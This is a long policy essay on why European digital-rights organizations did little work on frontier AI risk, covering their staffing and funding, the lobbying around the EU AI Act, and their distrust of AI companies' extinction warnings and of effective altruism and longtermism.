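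The organizations that work on AI and rights have few staff. EDRi had 17 staff and a student worker at the end of 2023, and 19 full-time staff and one part-timer two years later. Bits of Freedom budgeted for 11 full-time posts in 2024 to cover all its subjects, according to its *Our finances*. The European AI & Society Fund has a team of five. These organizations rarely publish how many people work on AI. EDRi's AI core group has 20 active member organizations and a few close allies, but AI is presumably one of several tasks for many of the people involved.

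EDRi's policy team of about seven had at least ten EU files to follow in 2025 besides the AI Act. They included a proposal to scan private messages for images of child abuse, a plan for police access to encrypted data, data retention, spyware, new powers for the police agency Europol, a law on people-smuggling, GDPR procedures, online age checks, and enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Omnibus added to this work in November. EDRi did not set the deadlines for several of these files, and Parliament would not repeat a vote on message-scanning for a group that had missed it.

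The timing also helps explain why EDRi had so little to do with the Code of Practice. From January to May 2025, the office and its members were writing a new strategy, with four rounds of feedback, and the third draft of the Code came out in March. EDRi's executive director left in June, a month before the final text came out, and her successor did not start until December. Three managers, including the head of policy, ran the office in the meantime. An organization in that position might well leave a long technical document to CDT Europe.

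Other groups were under strain too. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that a record 29 grantees asked for small grants for learning and wellbeing, and that one in five of these grants concerned the wellbeing of individual staff. In research described in the Fund's *Shaping the AI debate*, groups said that short-term grants require quick, measurable results and pull them away from slower work. This is a particular problem for work on catastrophic risk, because it is hard to show a funder after 18 months that the work has helped prevent a catastrophe.

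Money was short, but EDRi had some choice in how to spend it. It spent €670,410 on advocacy in 2025, or very roughly €96,000 for each member of its policy team. Hiring one more person to follow frontier AI would have cost about 4% of its income, which is a lot for an organization whose operating reserve covers only about four months. But EDRi also spent more than €200,000 that year on grants to members and partners, though donors had earmarked much of that money for grants. Its spending on advocacy hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although its income grew by 14%.

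What groups do once they can hire is better evidence of whether understaffing kept them from frontier work. The director of the European Disability Forum, quoted by the European AI & Society Fund, credits the fund with paying for a full-time AI policy officer, who helps the forum understand how AI affects disabled people. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group, used its grant to hire more staff and took on projects such as leading work on a national technical standard. In both cases, the new staff extended the organization's existing work. This is unsurprising, since the forum exists for disabled people and the grants came from a fund with a social-justice mission. The hires are therefore some evidence that lack of staff isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how much the choice of work reflected the groups' own priorities rather than their funders'.

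The director of the European Disability Forum also said that the forum used to rely on digital-rights organizations for guidance on AI. This weakens one objection to the explanation based on legal methods, which is that the 2021 drafters from outside digital rights took the same position as the rest. If the forum was relying on digital-rights organizations at the time, its agreement with them is hardly independent.

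### Did the money come first?

The European AI & Society Fund cannot have caused EDRi's call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. EDRi made that call in May 2020. According to the Fund's *Impact report*, its first open-call grantees began work in 2021. But EDRi describes Open Society as its longest-standing funder, and it is hard to find a time when EDRi held its present views without foundation money.

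EDRi's account of writing its 2025 to 2030 strategy is also evidence against direct control by funders. Three-quarters of its members and affiliates gave feedback on the drafts, and the general assembly adopted the text in May 2025. The office then presented it to funders and partners. The account is EDRi's own, and the people who wrote the drafts knew what foundations like to support. Even so, EDRi would hardly have needed to explain the strategy to funders afterwards if they had dictated it.

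The groups get their money from different sources. Bits of Freedom expected about 24% of its 2024 income to come from individual donors, compared with 2% for EDRi in 2023. epicenter.works received money from two regional chambers of labour, and AlgorithmWatch from a German ministry. Amnesty gets most of its money from public donations. None of them made frontier risk a priority, which suggests that the choice does not depend on any one kind of donor.

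These groups' funding is less varied than it seems. Open Society supported EDRi, Bits of Freedom and epicenter.works. Amnesty's technology programme is a grantee of the European AI & Society Fund. Adessium, a Dutch foundation, funds EDRi directly and also supports the Fund. Homo Digitalis describes the Fund's work as reporting risks such as unjust consequences for citizens and environmental damage. Staff also move between grantees and funders. Fanny Hidvégi, who spoke for Access Now in the Fund's interview, is now policy director of AI Collaborative, an Omidyar initiative that backs the Fund. These ties don't show why funders and grantees agree. Foundations may have shaped the groups, the groups may have persuaded the foundations, or people with the same outlook may work in both.

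The Fund's 2021 study predicted that US foundations would spend more on work against bias in AI, but by 2023 its contact at the MacArthur Foundation reported that the trend was already receding. European groups did not lose interest, and in 2025 CDT Europe and others fought hard to keep discrimination risks in the Code of Practice. This is some evidence that they acted from conviction and not just because funding was available, although European funders had not dropped the subject.

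There seems to be no public record of a foundation telling a European rights group to stay away from frontier risk. The closest evidence is in the Fund's *Shaping the AI debate*, which presents Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model as a story that "supercharged its valuation". A grantee could reasonably guess from this that the Fund would prefer a proposal about the power of AI companies to one about dangerous models. But the Fund published the remark in 2026, long after the groups had set their priorities.

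Rejected applications also stay private. In one recent call, the Fund received 325 applications and could pay for only 15. It could publish how many of the other 310 were about the most capable models without naming any applicant. A few dozen would suggest that groups wanted to do this work but could not get the money. If there were none, that would suggest either that groups did not want to do it or that they did not apply because they expected to be refused.

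## Distrust of large technology companies and their warnings

Rights groups commonly suspect that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, said that warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model "supercharged its valuation". A product that might end civilization sounds powerful, which can attract investors, and talk of extinction may distract lawmakers from present harms. Groups that see the warnings as advertising have a reason not to repeat them.

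### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch published the fullest version of this argument in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists had produced evidence against smoking, and the executives feared that the government would act on it. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Other industries copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube used the same defence in a March 2026 trial over whether the companies had designed addictive products. The nuclear industry, too, has always played down the danger of reactor accidents.

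Kayser-Bril, who heads AlgorithmWatch's journalism, argues that AI executives make discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look minor by announcing that their products could one day wipe out civilization. In his view, the warning also lets them claim that "only they" can control what they have built. He thinks the executives probably didn't plan this together, and more likely saw how powerful the story was and kept telling it.

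The argument therefore requires only that companies benefit from a warning and politicians respond to it, not that they conspire. One of its examples is weak, however. Kayser-Bril writes that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed train in California, and that the trick worked, but California began building the line in 2015.

The European part of the argument is that company leaders signed the warnings of 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated one of them, and the EU weakened the AI Act partly because of these warnings.

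### The signatures and the speech

Company leaders did sign the extinction statement of May 2023. Kayser-Bril's other example, a letter from March 2023, is less convincing. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Future of Life Institute published the letter, in which Musk and more than 1,000 technology figures asked for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest. A pause would have hurt OpenAI most, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. But Kayser-Bril has a point about Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

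Many who signed the extinction statement were academics with little to gain from OpenAI's valuation. A company can also profit from a true warning. Strong medical evidence showed that tobacco executives were wrong about smoking, and their motives only help explain why they resisted that evidence.

Kayser-Bril adds that until recently policymakers took "AI risks" to mean proven ones, and that Commission documents from 2021 do not mention societal collapse. But Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group on AI, had raised a similar subject in Brussels before then. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, he proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control, and nobody took him seriously. The organization's earlier report,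 *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), describes the expert group as dominated by industry.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning in her annual address to the Parliament on 13 September 2023. She quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023). Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules of American companies "a few seconds later". In the published text, more than 350 words separate the two passages, which is two or three minutes of speech. In between, she thanked the Parliament and the Council for their work on the AI Act, said that they must adopt it "as soon as possible", and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

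She only then mentioned the seven American companies that had agreed to voluntary rules. She wanted companies in Europe to follow the principles of the AI Act voluntarily "before it comes into force", so the promises were meant to cover the period until the law applied. Her wish to have tech companies on the global panel alongside scientists gives Kayser-Bril some support. But she also asked for a quick vote on the law, so she was probably not using extinction as an excuse for having none.

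### What the companies asked for

AI companies told EU officials that their models were not especially dangerous, so in their lobbying they behaved more like the tobacco and nuclear industries than Kayser-Bril's contrast suggests.

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *Time* after a freedom-of-information request, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its best-known model at the time. It opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the amendment. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers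 had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

OpenAI did not necessarily contradict itself, because GPT-3 could not do much damage and the extinction statement was about more capable systems. But at a meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI was still reassuring officials that it could adjust its models to refuse requests about dangerous substances. Researchers later showed that users could get around such refusals.

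The larger companies went further once the final negotiations began. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states, including a 134-page document in which Meta suggested new wording for dozens of articles. Google and Microsoft opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Microsoft also asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not on the market, although some frontier risks can arise before release. In the passages the group quotes, no company cites the danger of extinction as a reason to relax the other rules.

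Corporate Europe Observatory calls the focus on existential risk "useful to Big Tech" because, it argues, the subject gave executives access to senior politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future. The companies did have access. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Members of the Parliament had registered 277 by mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry. But the busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. That was two months before the extinction statement, so the companies did not need the statement to get meetings.

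### How the rules changed

The table shows what successive drafts would have required from the makers of general-purpose models.

| Date | Text or proposal | Duties for the makers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None specific to these models |
| Late 2022 | Council's position | Some of the high-risk requirements, with the details left to the Commission |
| March 2023 | Proposal by the Parliament's lead negotiators | All the high-risk requirements for systems such as ChatGPT |
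| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk assessment and other duties for foundation models, but no automatic high-risk label |
| October 2023 | Compromise under discussion | Tiers of duties, with regular outside checks on the most capable models |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation for nearly all, and risk testing and reduction for the most capable |

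Lawmakers weakened these duties twice. In the spring of 2023 the Parliament dropped the idea of labeling systems like ChatGPT high-risk, but its committees approved the milder text on 11 May, 19 days before the extinction statement. In December negotiators dropped the regular outside audits they had considered in October. The final Act still included binding duties, while the Commission's proposal had none.

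The high-risk rules also became weaker, and the timing fits Kayser-Bril's argument a little better. In late October, a few weeks after the speech, negotiators accepted the Commission's version of the self-assessment loophole that rights groups had opposed that summer. But the Parliament had already adopted its own version in June. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after OpenAI's 2022 paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

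Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act "a few months later". The clearest example is the Digital Omnibus, which her Commission proposed in November 2025, 26 months after the speech. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) blames the Omnibus on tech lobbying, helped by the Trump administration. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune (2025) that American pressure might have helped weaken the Code of Practice. Neither explanation involves fear of extinction.

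### Did the warnings help to weaken the Act?

The most serious threat to the rules on frontier developers came from governments that denied the claims in the warnings. On 9 November 2023, officials in a Council working group objected to any plan to regulate foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) calls this an unexpected setback. Only a week earlier, von der Leyen had spoken at Bletchley Park about priorities for AI safety (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023), but the objectors did not base their arguments on safety.

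In their joint paper that month, France, Germany and Italy called the code of conduct they wanted "mandatory self-regulation", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that companies would not have faced sanctions at first. TechInformed quotes the three governments as writing that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Microsoft had made much the same argument to the Commission in March, and OpenAI had made it before releasing ChatGPT. People who took the extinction statement seriously could not easily agree, because a model that escapes human control is dangerous whether or not anyone has built a product on it.

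The governments also had industries to protect. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up that had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the governments' turnaround to lobbying by American tech giants, though its own research suggests that national ambition mattered at least as much. IT trade associations joined the opposition on 27 November, and DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) sets out their objections to the proposed rules on general-purpose AI. Those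 arguing for looser rules did not cite worry about extinction as a reason.

If the warnings had any effect on the Act, they probably made it stricter. Weeks after the March letter, 12 of the Members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the law promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" to steer the development of very powerful AI. One of them, Dragoș Tudorache, found the call for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", but told Fox News that it was another signal to give the subject serious political attention. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, also cites Altman and the open letters while arguing for regulation.

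The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, also opposed voluntary rules. It signed Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, a letter to the negotiators that probably dates from late November 2023. The 12 signatories opposed voluntary codes for general-purpose models, wanted to keep compulsory assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and rejected the companies' claim that harm from AI had not yet arrived. They included the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a rights group, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which in the same month called the focus on existential risk useful to Big Tech. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the March letter, was therefore defending protections that, by Kayser-Bril's account, the warnings served to bury. One letter doesn't show how much lobbying AI safety organizations did.

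Some evidence supports Kayser-Bril's last step. In October 2023 Microsoft argued for rules on "only the most capable category of models", which would have freed weaker models from these duties, including those that produce prejudiced text. This is the best example of a company using concern about the frontier to escape other rules. But the remaining duties would have fallen on OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Google also asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

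The law in 2026 also fits his argument in one respect. The duties on systemic risk are enforceable, while the EU has delayed most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. One would expect roughly this if politicians had come to care more about catastrophe than about discrimination. But the Commission said it delayed the rules because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. For general-purpose models, companies could already use the finished Code of Practice.

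The warnings could also have distracted officials without leaving much trace in documents, for example if an official spent less time on discrimination after reading the extinction statement. Experiments on the public found no consistent effect of this kind, though officials may differ. Still, the companies' ordinary lobbying visibly helped to weaken the Act, and there is no clear sign that their warnings did.

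### The policy brief of April 2023

People who distrusted the companies were among the first to demand rules for their most general models. In April 2023, between the two warnings, researchers from AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Mozilla, among others, argued in the policy brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the AI Act must not exempt such models (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, is a prominent critic of talk about existential risk.

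The Commission's draft had tied most duties to a system's intended use, so the developer of a model with no particular use could avoid them. Gebru and colleagues gave several reasons to close this gap:

- General-purpose models had already produced hate speech and repeated private data from their training material, including phone numbers and medical documents.
- A company that builds on a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it cannot remove faults that the developer put there.
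- The Council's draft let developers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The brief compares this to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone of how companies use their data.

They wanted regulation to cover data collection, development and testing as well as the finished product. They also opposed narrow standard tests, which could turn scrutiny into a "superficial checkbox exercise". They warned against writing the law around ChatGPT because other kinds of general-purpose AI would follow.

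The brief doesn't discuss weapons or loss of control, and most of its examples are of documented harm. But a duty to examine a model during development would also apply to one that could help someone make a virus. These demands are at least partly work on frontier risk, if that includes anything that would reduce the danger.

The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories, including institutions. AlgorithmWatch was the only European rights organization among the institutions, and two of its directors, Matthias Spielkamp and Angela Müller, also signed personally. Leufer of Access Now signed only as an individual. EDRi, Amnesty and CDT Europe are not on the list. The absence of a Brussels network means little, because the organizers were mostly American researchers looking for expert support.

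The list also includes people who work on AI safety. Dan Hendrycks signed a month before his Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Four people from The Future Society and several from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, also signed. They disagreed with Gebru about which dangers mattered most, but agreed that developers should not escape the law.

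### What distrust explains

In one text, AlgorithmWatch both called talk of doom "a red herring" that distracts from the harm people already suffer and demanded that the AI Act regulate general-purpose AI. On 20 November 2023, two days after the French, German and Italian paper began to circulate, its *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) called it "highly irresponsible" to exempt generative AI from regulation. The distrust explanation predicts this combination of dismissing the warning and defending binding rules when they were in danger.

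In his comments on the OpenAI paper, Leufer complained that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse when someone proposes to "set that as a regulatory floor". A law that made those measures mandatory would catch a company that was bluffing, and would also do some good if the company's fears were sincere. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes with approval a similar complaint from The Future Society, which criticized developers for warning regulators of great danger while racing to build more capable models. Some rights groups and some AI safety organizations therefore share a distrust of the companies.

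Rights groups also distrusted technology companies before the warnings appeared. In February 2023, before either open letter, Corporate Europe Observatory reported on tech companies' attempts to weaken the AI Act. The executives' signatures gave these groups another reason for distrust. Amnesty, for example, complained about the "double irony" of warnings from the people who build the technology.

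Distrust explains quite well why these groups rejected the companies' framing, but not why most of them did so little work on the risk. A group that disbelieves OpenAI should want someone else to test OpenAI's models, and should pay close attention when companies fight a rule. EDRi's Sarah Chander did object that the Parliament's position covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the groups jointly demanded duties on general-purpose AI and warned against giving in to tech lobbying. Yet the coalition's joint letters in the last weeks of the 2023 negotiations were about policing and migration, even though the companies were then fighting the rules on foundation models.

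In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* defended the Code of Practice's rules on advanced AI after Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The group carried out the investigation with LobbyControl, and Agence Europe covered it in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. EDRi trusts Meta little more than Corporate Europe Observatory does, but EDRi's annual report for 2025 describes no work on the Code. Distrust cannot explain why the two groups differed, though their staff, expertise or priorities could.

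Distrust may still have influenced the remedies that groups chose. The Press Council of South Africa's *EU's pivot to 'competitive' industrial policy risks rights-based tech* describes a Brussels conference panel where Maria Luisa Stasi of ARTICLE 19 spoke of "epistemic capture", meaning that policymakers mostly hear what corporations want them to hear. She sees breaking up concentrated corporate power as a necessary step towards accountability, and had recently sued Microsoft over its cloud licences. Seda Gürses, an academic on the panel, argued that words like "generative AI" distract people from the companies' growing control over computing infrastructure. People who see the problem this way would naturally start with competition law. A successful case could reduce Microsoft's power in the cloud market, but it would not require any company to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

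## Distrust of effective altruism and longtermism

Some rights advocates distrust both the AI companies and the non-profits that warn of catastrophe. They object to effective altruism, whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk, and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. A group that sees AI safety as the project of a movement it dislikes might avoid the subject even if it thought the danger was real.

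### What the two ideas claim

Effective altruism starts from the observation that some ways of helping do far more good than others. A donor may save many more lives by buying mosquito nets for a poor country than by giving the same sum to a hospital at home. Some members also choose careers this way. Fortune (2022) describes "earning to give", in which young people take highly paid jobs to donate more. Sam Bankman-Fried said this was why he went into finance and then cryptocurrency, so the collapse of his exchange, FTX, hurt the movement's reputation too.

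Longtermists add that people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now. If humanity lasts another 100,000 years, with ten billion people born in each century, ten trillion people have yet to live. Extinction would prevent all of those lives. To compare projects, a longtermist can multiply:

*expected lives saved = cut in the chance of extinction × number of lives at stake*

A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million therefore saves ten million expected lives, ten times as many as a vaccination campaign that is certain to save one million people. The table gives the results for larger and smaller reductions in that risk.

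| Cut in the chance of extinction | Counting only the 8 billion people alive today | Counting 10 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 billion |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 billion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, if future people count, a project that will almost certainly make no difference still ranks above one that is sure to save 5,000 people. Many effective altruists don't accept this conclusion, and some give only to global health or animal welfare. But critics mostly have the right-hand column in mind.

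### Rights as limits

Suppose a government could lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million if it read everyone's private messages, because it might catch someone using AI to design a virus. By longtermist reckoning, that reduction is worth ten million lives, and the lost privacy of 450 million people in the EU could hardly outweigh it.

A rights advocate would say that adding up benefits and harms is the wrong way to judge an action. Loi and colleagues cite the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described rights as side-constraints, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Benefits to other people don't remove these limits.

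European law is less strict than Nozick. The ban on torture has no exceptions, but privacy is subject to the proportionality test, so judges weigh harms and benefits. But they don't let an enormous number on one side settle the case.

The objection is strongest when a safety measure would itself violate rights, as the message-reading plan would. It is weaker against most demands on frontier developers. A duty to test whether a model can help make a bioweapon, for example, limits a company's freedom to do business, which EU law routinely restricts, but it doesn't take away anyone's privacy or right to a fair trial. A group can therefore support the duty while completely rejecting longtermist calculations.

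The two sides also disagree about how to spend limited time and money, and side-constraints offer little guidance on that. A rights group that takes a face-recognition case and turns down a welfare case violates nobody's rights, but it has still prioritized one over the other.

### Access Now and the "billionaire-backed" movement

Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* is the harshest of the rights groups' texts. It is undated, but it refers to the AI Act's adoption "this year" and the "upcoming" AI Action Summit, so it must be from late 2024. Most of the article is about other problems, such as exemptions for police and the military, and industry lobbying.

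Access Now calls effective altruism a "more complex threat" to AI governance based on human rights. It complains of a "mushrooming" of advocacy organizations, "often with the word 'future' in their names", that are aligned with the "billionaire-backed" movement. Access Now writes that some on the fringes have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies. Even the moderate ones, in its view, take a "radically utilitarian approach", meaning they judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare. It considers this "fundamentally misaligned with human rights" and a distraction from real harm.

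The article doesn't name any of these organizations, but the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society are obvious candidates. Both have signed joint texts with rights groups, and the institute's include the 2021 statement that Access Now helped to draft. They may have signed for tactical reasons, but their signatures are still some evidence against the claim that such groups are fundamentally at odds with human rights.

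Access Now also writes of "science fiction risks that will never materialize", but gives no argument that they never will. This claim goes well beyond the complaint about utilitarianism, because effective altruists could have a bad moral theory and still be right that a model can help someone make a virus.

The article is the clearest sign that at least one rights organization, Access Now, both distrusts the movement and disbelieves in the risk. It is hard to say which came first. Access Now may have dismissed the risk because of who was warning about it, or it may have disliked the movement for spending so much on a risk it already considered imaginary.

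### AlgorithmWatch's objections to the method

Loi and colleagues are more careful in their September 2025 paper for AlgorithmWatch. They accept that future people matter and that society should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the "problematic intellectual apparatus" that longtermists have built on this claim.

One part of it is what they call technological determinism. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that his company was now confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general cognitive abilities. If everyone assumes such a system is coming, public debate covers only how to make it safe, and citizens never get to ask whether anyone should build it.

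This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it fits AI safety organizations less well. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and PauseAI takes its name from the same demand. Neither would have much reason to ask for a pause if it thought the technology was inevitable. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) assumes that AGI is possible, but adds, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

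The charge of false precision is stronger. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so estimates of the risk rely on experts' personal judgement. Loi and colleagues mention an estimate of about 5% by 2070 and note that researchers who produce such figures call them "highly-unstable". Multiplying a guess by ten trillion gives an answer no better than the guess. This is a severe problem in the bottom half of the table, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million effect from a one-in-a-billion effect, yet the answers differ by a factor of a thousand.

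Loi and colleagues overstate the point when they write that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies, such as those of coin flips. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a version that uses personal judgements of probability. Governments also have to rely on such judgements when they prepare for kinds of war that have never happened. A group that puts present harms first avoids writing down a probability for catastrophic AI risk, but it still assumes that the risk is small or that the group can do little about it.

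Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. Human rights violations may erode democracy, and weakened democracies may then fail to cooperate against threats to humanity's survival. Loi and colleagues say this link would need empirical research. If they are right, longtermists have a reason to fund rights groups.

Their last objection is that longtermism is not neutral, because it relies on calculations that favour whatever can be counted, and dignity and justice are hard to count. It looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so work to prevent it seems to favour no political side. They conclude that near-term and long-term work are "structurally at odds" because one framework "is designed to override the other".

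That is true of a longtermist who decides everything by the multiplication, but not of someone who cares about future people and also accepts rights as limits. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the philosophers who wrote the best-known defence of strong longtermism, have tried to show that it doesn't depend on judging actions purely by their consequences. Loi and colleagues reply in a footnote that Greaves and MacAskill still treat people as bearers of value instead of as ends in themselves.

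The practical disagreement can be narrow. In another footnote, Loi and colleagues discuss job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI that they looked at in August 2025. They write that both companies "appropriately prioritize" tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and call these tests "justified safety measures", but they complain about the staff working on more speculative scenarios. AlgorithmWatch therefore supports one of the main demands of AI safety organizations, and its position differs greatly from Access Now's view that the risks will never materialize.

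The paper is less convincing when it attributes some of the two schools' support to their fit with the political activity of "the current US administration". Two months later, Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist funders, whom he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration clearly did not like effective altruists, though it may have liked Silicon Valley's optimism about AGI.

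### The case that doesn't need future generations

AlgorithmWatch's example was a 1% chance of extinction, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Anyone who accepts that probability and thinks a policy could remove most of the risk has a strong reason to act, even without counting future people.

Some effective altruists have made this argument themselves. The American blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the movement, wrote in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, so talk of the distant future mostly makes the danger sound less urgent than it is.

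In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments use for road safety, already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They also admit that following the longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments cannot use it as a guide. This admission is close to AlgorithmWatch's complaint, although Shulman and Thornley want more work on AI risk.

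Human-rights law requires governments to protect people from dangerous activities. A claim based on that duty doesn't have to appeal to future generations or multiply the probability of a harm by its size. It also avoids an objection that a rights advocate might make to cost-benefit analysis, which is that it still adds up costs and benefits.

AI safety organizations seldom mention future generations in their best-known public appeals. The extinction statement of 2023 compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, both of which threaten people alive now. That year PauseAI's founder, the Dutch software engineer Joep Meindertsma, told Khatsenkova in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, a Euronews report, that there was "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months". He was wrong, and a rights group could reasonably hold such predictions against the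 safety groups, but the predictions have nothing to do with longtermism.

Longtermism does matter when the likely benefit is tiny. A new law that cut the risk by only one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives among people alive today. Plenty of ordinary health programmes could compete with that, but hardly any could compete with a law that cut the risk by a full percentage point. Nobody knows which figure is closer for any real law, so some of the quarrel about moral philosophy is a disagreement about how well safety measures work.

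### Who speaks for civil society

The European AI & Society Fund made a more practical complaint in its June 2023 review of funding. It described "a flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism" that had helped push existential risk into the AI debate. It gave the example of the Future of Life Institute, which had just published the letter asking for a pause. The institute attends many of the same European policy forums as the Fund's grantees. The Fund feared that many policymakers would take the institute's opinion as the "civil society view" and that groups working on rights, social justice and affected communities would go unheard.

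The Fund's claim that most of the institute's money came from Elon Musk's foundation doesn't fit the institute's accounts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that Musk paid for its first programme of research grants, shortly after the institute began in 2014. Fortune (2022) reported that his foundation had sent the institute $4 million and that he was one of its advisers. But the institute's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* reproduces, show that one other gift was far larger than these sums. The figure for 2025 comes from the institute's audited accounts.

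| Period | Contributions to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020, in total | $13.5 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million |
| 2022 | $22,000 |
| 2023 | $4.9 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million |

The jump in 2021 came from cryptocurrency donated by Vitalik Buterin, whom the institute calls "our largest donor by far". Even if Musk had given every dollar that arrived before 2021, plus the $4 million, his share of the total up to the end of that year would be less than 3%. It would still be under 4% after subtracting the roughly $214 million the institute lost when it sold assets in 2021 and 2022.

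The mistake probably came from the press or from an official register. A Reuters report on the pause letter, carried by ThePrint, cited the EU's transparency register for the claim that the Musk Foundation was the institute's primary funder. Reuters corrected the same claim in a later story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023). The corrected version, dated 5 April, more than two months before the Fund's review, calls the foundation a major donor. The Fund had some excuse, because Buterin's gift was not widely known. In March 2024, *AI apocalypse* (Bordelon, 2024) described the institute's fortune as "previously unreported".

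The institute still seems to depend on Buterin's money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025. Nearly all of that came from the Lightcone Foundation, and the institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. The accounts don't show where Lightcone got the money. The institute reported $379 million of expenses in 2022, when its net assets fell from $537 million to $12 million. It says it covered its 2025 spending from funds that work as an endowment. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page put income from individual and new donors in 2024 at $85,000, although the tax filing shows $21.1 million in contributions. Most likely, the institute moved most of Buterin's gift to related bodies, which now pay it back in instalments.

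So the Fund named the wrong man, but it was right that the institute depends on one very rich person from the technology world. The Fund complains that the founders of such philanthropies tend to keep more control than traditional foundations allow, but the institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, does have a role, as one of its five directors.

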